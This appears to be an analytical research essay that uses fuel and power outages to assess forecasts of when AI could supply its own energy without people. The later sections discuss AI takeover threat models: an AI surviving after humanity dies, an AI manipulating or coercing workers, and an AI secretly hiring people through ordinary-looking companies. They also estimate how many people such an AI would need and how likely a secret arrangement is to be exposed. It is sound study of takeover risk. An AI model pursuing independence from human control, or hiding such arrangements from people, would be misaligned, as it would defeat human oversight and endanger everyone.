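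New York passed a law in 2013 requiring many gas stations near highway exits and evacuation routes in and around New York City to have wiring for a generator. The owner still has to bring a generator and connect it. A permanent generator can start by itself when the grid fails, which would suit a driverless terminal better. But it typically needs an oil change after a few hundred hours of running, so in a long blackout someone would have to service it in the second or third week.

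### A closed pipeline and missing drivers

The Colonial Pipeline runs from Texas to New Jersey and carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut it down on May 7, 2021 and began restarting it on the evening of May 12. Tank farms along the route still held fuel, and staff ran one section by hand to move some of it north.

Motorists rushed to fill up anyway. At the peak, more than 16,000 stations had no fuel, according to the price-tracking company GasBuddy. American Airlines added refueling stops to two long flights from Charlotte, and regulators relaxed the limits on tanker drivers' hours. The shortage continued after the pipeline restarted because fuel moves through it at about walking pace and takes more than two weeks to get from Houston to New York Harbor.

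A terminal with enough storage could have kept operating through the shutdown without fuel deliveries. Its 50 diesel trucks would have burned about 39,000 gallons before the pipeline restarted, enough to fill roughly four site tanks. With only one tank, the terminal would have needed tanker deliveries throughout the shutdown and would have competed for them with thousands of empty filling stations.

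Britain had plenty of fuel in September 2021, but too few drivers to deliver it. The pandemic had interrupted driving tests, and many drivers had retired or left the country. On September 23, BP said it was closing a few stations because it couldn't supply them. Motorists started queuing, and within three days the trade body for independent stations estimated that up to two-thirds of its members' nearly 5,500 sites had run out of fuel.

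The government put soldiers on standby and trained them to handle fuel. About 200 service personnel, half of them drivers, began work on October 4, when the crisis was already easing in most regions. Civilian drivers had kept delivering, and motorists with full tanks had stopped queuing. If each of the 100 military drivers delivered three loads a day, together they would have carried less than a tenth of the country's normal supply.

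Driverless tankers would have solved the driver shortage, but someone would still have had to connect the hoses. In the British case, the initial loss of deliveries was small and panic buying caused most of the shortage, so the size of the initial loss is a poor guide to how fast a fuel shortage spreads. A driverless fleet that kept refueling at its usual rate would drain its own storage tank no faster than before, but it could still find the public pumps empty.

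### Diesel above $6.50 a gallon

The 2026 disruption affected more oil than any of these, but American carriers felt it mainly as higher prices. The conflict with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet of the Persian Gulf. American refiners buy crude and sell fuel on a world market, so the price of diesel rose in the United States too.

Diesel in the United States rose 18 cents in a week to an average of $5.313 a gallon in late July, according to *Diesel prices rise again with Middle East conflicts* (Wolfe, 2026). On September 11, Scripps News' *Diesel hits record $6 a gallon in US* (2026) carried warnings of more expensive food and deliveries. Less than two weeks later, *Trucking faces another fuel shock as diesel tops $6.50* (Hume, 2026) reported that the price had passed $6.50.

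The rise in diesel prices between late July and late September would have added about $8,500 to the 50 diesel trucks' daily fuel bill of $38,000. That increase is most of what the fleet spends on repairs. A carrier can pass some of the cost on to customers or park its least profitable trucks, and either choice reduces the demand for fuel. High prices therefore ration diesel while keeping it available to buyers who can pay.

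Diesel prices then fell through November. In the week to December 2 they dropped by 22 cents, falling in every region and most sharply in the Midwest, according to Hume (2026) in *Diesel prices extend November decline as Strait of Hormuz tensions resurface*. By then, Iran had renewed its threats over the Strait of Hormuz.

An electric fleet with its own solar farm would have been largely protected from these increases. A fleet charging from the public grid would have been partly protected, because little American electricity comes from oil.

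### How the loop delays repairs, and what breaks it

Fuel and power fail together because each depends on the other. Refineries and fuel pumps need electricity, while diesel runs line crews' bucket trucks, fuel tankers, and the backup generators at hospitals, phone masts and control rooms. If a storm cuts both, crews may be short of fuel until a tank farm reopens, which may not happen until they restore its power.

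After Sandy, tens of thousands of line workers came to help from other states, and the Air Force flew in utility trucks from California. These vehicles needed fuel in a region that was rationing it, but they didn't need much. If 1,000 bucket trucks each burn 25 gallons a day, three or four tanker loads a day would supply them. Governments can keep repairs going with a modest fuel reserve, as long as somebody sets it aside and delivers it.

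Spain's blackout ended before the loss of power could cause a fuel shortage. The government sent extra fuel to some hospitals' generators and planned to release three days of strategic oil reserves as a precaution, although it saw no sign of a shortage. Generator fumes killed three of the at least seven people who died because of the blackout, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*.

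A single site can break the loop for a while with its own storage. This is easiest at a diesel terminal, where a small generator can run the pumps until the tank is empty. An electric depot needs far more backup because it supplies the trucks with electricity. If a diesel generator provided that backup, the depot would soon need tanker deliveries too.

A microgrid with solar panels and batteries avoids that. The Spanish blackout began around midday in spring, so a depot with the 28 MW of panels and 60 MWh of storage from the earlier example could have charged its trucks all afternoon, filled its batteries and lasted until the grid returned the next morning, provided its inverter could run without the grid.

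The Texas freeze would have been much harder on it. With snow on the panels and the trucks using 121 MWh a day in the cold, four days without the grid would have required 484 MWh of storage, or about 97 battery containers. For the same four days, the diesel fleet would have needed an additive to stop the fuel from gelling and about 29,000 gallons of diesel, which fits in three ordinary site tanks.

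## Forecasts and arguments about machines that supply their own energy

After these failures, people repaired the grids, restarted the pipeline and drove the tankers. Forecasters disagree about when machines could do such work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, thinks that by 2036 AI will probably be able to run its own energy supply and everything else it needs. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, guesses it will be closer to 2076.

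### What counts as self-sufficient

In January 2026, Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with their chips, factories, power supply and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To keep running, the AI systems would need robots to maintain the power infrastructure and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power sources. A solar farm that runs for years without maintenance meets only a small part of what the systems would need to keep running.

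Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, gave it a 2.5 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2026. Nothing in today's energy supply suggests that it has arrived, but this is only a weak test of such a low forecast.

Her definition requires that machines already do the work or be able to take it over in time. In her example, people still build and maintain power plants after AI has learned to do it. If those people died, the AI systems might not be able to build and deploy robots fast enough to save the grid, though she allows that they might find another solution.

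Cotra expects the AI industry to put such abilities to use within a couple of years because automation would be profitable, the industry is lightly regulated, and AI companies could take over the work of any supplier that moved too slowly. Experience with energy supply gives some reason to expect a longer delay. Some safety rules still require a person at the tanker or the fuel pump. An AI company could avoid many of these rules by building its own solar farm, but construction takes time. Fortescue has plenty of money and land, yet it expects its private grid to take until 2028. People are building that grid, however, so it is weak evidence about how fast capable robots could build one.

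In a later post, Planned Obsolescence divides the path to full automation into stages. A sector reaches "adequacy" when it can produce anything at all with no people in it. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow it down more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise its output. Cotra argues that no major sector has reached adequacy yet, because output would fall to zero without people.

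For energy, that figure depends on how long one waits. An abandoned off-grid solar farm could produce power for years, but its output would eventually reach zero because nothing there can make a new inverter.

### Lee's last one percent

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (*Asterisk*, 2026), Cotra and Lee debate Cotra's forecast for self-sufficient AI. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 percent.

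Lee bases this partly on watching robots spread more slowly than he expected. Six years earlier, he saw Starship's delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human labor and thin profit margins slowed their spread, since the hardware already worked.

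His main argument is that a specialized machine can often do 95 to 99 percent of a job, and hiring a person for the rest is cheaper than building a machine that does everything. The person carries parts to a robot bolted to the factory floor, repairs it when it breaks, or unloads a self-driving truck. The company then expands by adding both machines and people.

Driverless vehicles still generally depend on people to connect them to their energy supply. Waymo's cars drive themselves to a charger, where a contractor plugs them in. Rocsys makes a robot that can do the plugging in, but advertises it as a way to make existing staff more productive. On a driverless tanker run, a person would still connect the hoses.

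Lee adds that the remaining tasks are scattered, so a small amount of work can require many people. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be at that mine. The same applies to charging. If robots plugged in all 4,000 of Waymo's cars once a day and failed 1 percent of the time, fixing the 40 daily failures at ten minutes each would take less than seven hours, or about one person's shift. But the cars are in 14 cities, and keeping one technician on duty around the clock in each would take 4.2 full-time workers per city, or about 59 in all.

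Some of the remaining work in the diesel chain is also done in short, infrequent periods. Refineries need their large turnaround crews only once every few years, so refiners would save little by automating that work, even though it is essential.

### Cotra's answer, and the number of robots it needs

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining tasks together, and compares this with how AI took on intellectual work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but coding, conversation and essay writing arrived at around the same time, once developers trained systems on a very broad range of material. She thinks robots' "brains" limit them more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could make existing bodies useful fairly quickly.

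A robot of that kind could plug in a car, free a jammed charging arm and replace an inverter, so nobody would have to design a machine for each job. Lee doubts that robot bodies are ready. Human hands have fine touch and precise control, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot might have to return to the factory after a week with a worn-out elbow motor.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They consider this growth a poor guide to future production, because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing and few of the robots could do useful work. The world's supply of precision reducers, the gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb, currently limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

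They also consider what would happen if robots became useful enough to set off a rush of orders at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. They assume that people still run the factories, and they leave out any speed-up from robots building robots.

The American plant operators, dispatchers, line workers and tanker drivers counted earlier total about 197,000. At 1.5 to 3 million robots a year, factories could make one for each of them in three to seven weeks. The count leaves out workers at oil wells, refineries and equipment factories, but the comparison suggests that the number of robots might not be the main obstacle.

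The robots' durability could determine how much work the factories have. If each of the 197,000 robots needed a factory repair every week, as in Lee's example, the factories would have to handle about 10 million repairs a year, compared with about 100,000 replacements a year if each robot lasted two years.

Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned equipment to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. Operators have begun adapting charging equipment in this way, with guide funnels and wireless pads. Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would make him expect self-sufficient AI sooner, even if the robots were not very good. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential.

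The working fleets support Lee's description of the present. Machines have taken over driving, some charging and some fueling, and people still do the awkward tasks that are left. But depot staffing in 2026 would look the same whether those tasks were about to be automated or would need people for another fifty years, so it can't show how quickly robots will learn unfamiliar repairs, which is what Cotra's forecast mostly depends on.

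### Would killing everyone switch off the AI?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, made an older argument that AI's current dependence on people gives them some protection. It was responding to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suggested that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. The group replied that an AI that killed everyone today would probably destroy itself too, because people run the power plants, replace broken parts and make the chips, which last perhaps five to seven years. An AI with long-term goals would have to survive to pursue them, so it would have a strong reason to keep people alive.

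The evidence on energy strongly supports the claim that the present grid needs people, but how much this protects people would depend on an AI's power source. Without them, an AI that relied on coal power might have electricity for less than two days, while one with its own solar farm might have it for years. AI Impacts acknowledges that an AI with no long-term goals might not care whether it lost power, and facts about power plants can't establish what an AI's goals would be.

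AI Impacts considers whether an AI could learn to run everything first. It argues that the AI would have to test those skills in the real world to be confident in them, and that people would notice an AI running its own grid or chip factory much more easily than one lying about its goals. For energy, this seems too optimistic. Companies already test unattended power supplies and driverless electric fleets for ordinary commercial and scientific reasons, as with Halley's turbine and Fortescue's private grid. People would see another such project but have little reason to find it suspicious.

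Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the AI Impacts post that everyone already accepts that a power-seeking AI would need people for some time, and that the useful question is how long. He thinks the post exaggerates the difficulties because it doesn't work through how an AI could solve them, and so misses "obvious partial mitigations". He suggests starting with the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company, a job people might give to an AI within a decade or two, and asking what that person could do to help an AI keep running without humans.

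Such a person could approve solar panels, batteries, spare inverters and a control system that works without the grid. A company might buy all of these anyway to protect itself from blackouts.

Such purchases become much harder at the scale of a large data center. A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh a day. At a winter capacity factor of 15 percent, it needs 667 MW of solar panels on about 4,000 acres, plus 280 battery containers for a 14-hour night. A finance chief could not buy that much equipment unnoticed, and it still wouldn't power the data center through several cloudy days. Byrnes's objection is therefore stronger for an AI that can run on modest hardware, or that can shut down most of its computers and wait.

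Readers raised other possibilities in reply to the post *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI). One argued that an AI able to kill everyone at once could also foresee the problem and would secure its independence first. Another expected the most economical route to independence to involve keeping some people at work, possibly for generations.

A third reader worried that a much less capable AI might seize computers, communications and power without thinking through the consequences, then need a repair and find nobody left to do it. Its dependence on people would doom it but wouldn't have protected them, because dependence deters only an AI that understands it.

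### One solar panel and two robots

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, predicts that almost as soon as human-level AI exists, some of it will be able to survive indefinitely without people. He expects a new kind of AI that needs far less computing power than today's and can match a person while running on about one gaming graphics card. Enough chips would already exist to run hundreds of millions of copies.

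Commenters below the post discussed a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies, leaving one very able, human-level AI on a chip connected to a solar panel, with two robots that it controls remotely. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centers, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from salvaged parts. A critic objected that the power plants would fail within weeks and leave the AI with no electricity. Someone replied that a solar panel doesn't need a power plant, and the critic then accepted that such an AI could rebuild its supply chains, slowly and painfully.

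The energy part of this story is sound. A computer with one gaming card might draw 500 watts, or 12 kWh a day, and two small robots might use another 10 kWh. Supplying that 22 kWh a day at a winter capacity factor of 15 percent would take about 6 kW of panels, which fit on the roof of a house. A salvaged 90 kWh robotaxi battery would cover four sunless days. Many home solar systems switch off when the grid fails, so the robots would have to rewire one, a job an electrician can do with common parts.

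The world's existing solar panels might be enough for even a large population of such machines. A hundred million of these computers would draw 50,000 MW. At a yearly capacity factor of 25 percent, they would need 200,000 MW of panels, less than a tenth of the capacity already installed worldwide.

Powering one chip and two robots doesn't show that anything could power and maintain a freight network. The 50 electric trucks in the earlier example use 100 MWh a day, about 4,500 times as much as the AI and its two robots. They also need high-power chargers where they stop, passable roads and new batteries every year or two.

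The AI in the thought experiment doesn't need freight at first. It can use what it finds nearby, and a salvaged electric car could bring parts from the next town. It would need freight once it tried to make new chips, because the materials and machines come from many distant places. The trucks would probably have to be electric by then, since even well-kept diesel lasts only about two years. Solar panels often last 25 years or more, so the AI might have decades to prepare.

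The weak points in the story are mostly unrelated to energy. The robots can multiply only if they build copies faster than they wear out. A robot that needs three months to build a copy has to last longer than that, with time left over for finding parts and making repairs. A humanoid of the kind Denain and Rivière describe has 20 to 40 precision reducers, which would be hard to make from scrap cars, though a simple robot on wheels would need fewer. If each robot was a little cruder than the one that built it, the group might die out even with plenty of electricity.

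Byrnes's assumption that one graphics card will be enough to run a human-level AI matters at least as much. If the AI needed a 100 MW data center, a roof full of solar panels could not power it. Facts about chargers, grids or diesel can't show whether the assumption is right.

### People who keep the energy flowing

An AI may not have to replace the people who supply its energy if it can get them to work for it. Cotra points out that AI systems could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what the systems need, perhaps in secret. She also thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

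Lee can imagine an AI directing a society of people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. He hopes people would refuse to live that way, but he thinks it could become technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. Byrnes describes a slower route in which AI first gains power, and people then keep building chips and robots for decades until the AI no longer needs human help.

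People already do most energy work for strangers who pay, so getting it done takes no coercion or unusual persuasion. Waymo's tow-truck drivers take their jobs through an app. A tanker driver delivers to a site because the customer has an account, and usually never meets whoever placed the order. An AI with access to money could order diesel, hire an electrician or rent a charging depot through a company that looked ordinary. The workers could stop the supply, but they wouldn't know they had any reason to.

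Workers who did know could act quickly. If tanker drivers refused to deliver, the 50 diesel trucks would empty a site tank within two days. A utility can cut off a single customer by opening a breaker, though this does little to stop a customer with its own panels and batteries. If the AI's computers were scattered among ordinary customers, the utility might have to cut off everyone to stop them, which could kill people, as the blackout in Spain and Portugal did.

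AI Impacts accepts that an AI might enslave or persuade the skilled workers it needs, but considers it much harder to do this to all of them around the world than to a small chosen group. This argument is convincing for the full supply chain behind a gallon of diesel or a new chip, but much less so for a solar farm, which a few electricians can look after. Evidence about energy can show how many people an AI would have to win over, but not how persuasive it would be.

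### A million people or a thousand

Cotra wants researchers to work out how many people AI still depends on and to track how that number falls. She guesses that it is tens of millions today. She considers it very important whether the number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because once it falls to a few thousand or a few hundred, coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to sustain an AI takeover. Lee doubts that thousands would be enough even with far more automation, because so many tasks in mining, logging and cable repair are spread across the world.

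For daily operation, an electric fleet with its own solar farm could come close to Cotra's lower figures. By the earlier estimate, the 50 electric trucks would need about 12 mechanics and solar workers, allowing for days off. At that rate, a thousand people could run 83 such sites with more than 4,000 trucks. Robots would have to plug the trucks in, and few of the workers would have time for anything else.

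These thousand people would depend on many others for parts. If each truck wears out a battery every 18 months, 4,000 trucks need about 2,700 new batteries a year, along with tires, sensors and inverters. Stockpiled spares could meet that need for a few years, but after that the count has to include miners, chemical workers and battery makers. A diesel fleet could not run with anywhere near as few as a thousand people, since a maintenance shutdown at a single large refinery can take more workers than that.

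The number of people involved also affects whether the arrangement could stay secret. Suppose each person has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it, independently of the others. With 100 people, the chance of exposure is about 10 percent. With 1,000 it is 63 percent, and with a million, exposure is practically certain. The true odds could be very different, because people influence one another and an AI might choose them carefully or watch them closely.

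The American employment figures cover part of the count Cotra wants, but they include everyone who supplies the whole country's energy. An AI population that needed only a few data centers, factories and truck routes could manage with a fraction of these workers, provided it could keep those particular people at work.
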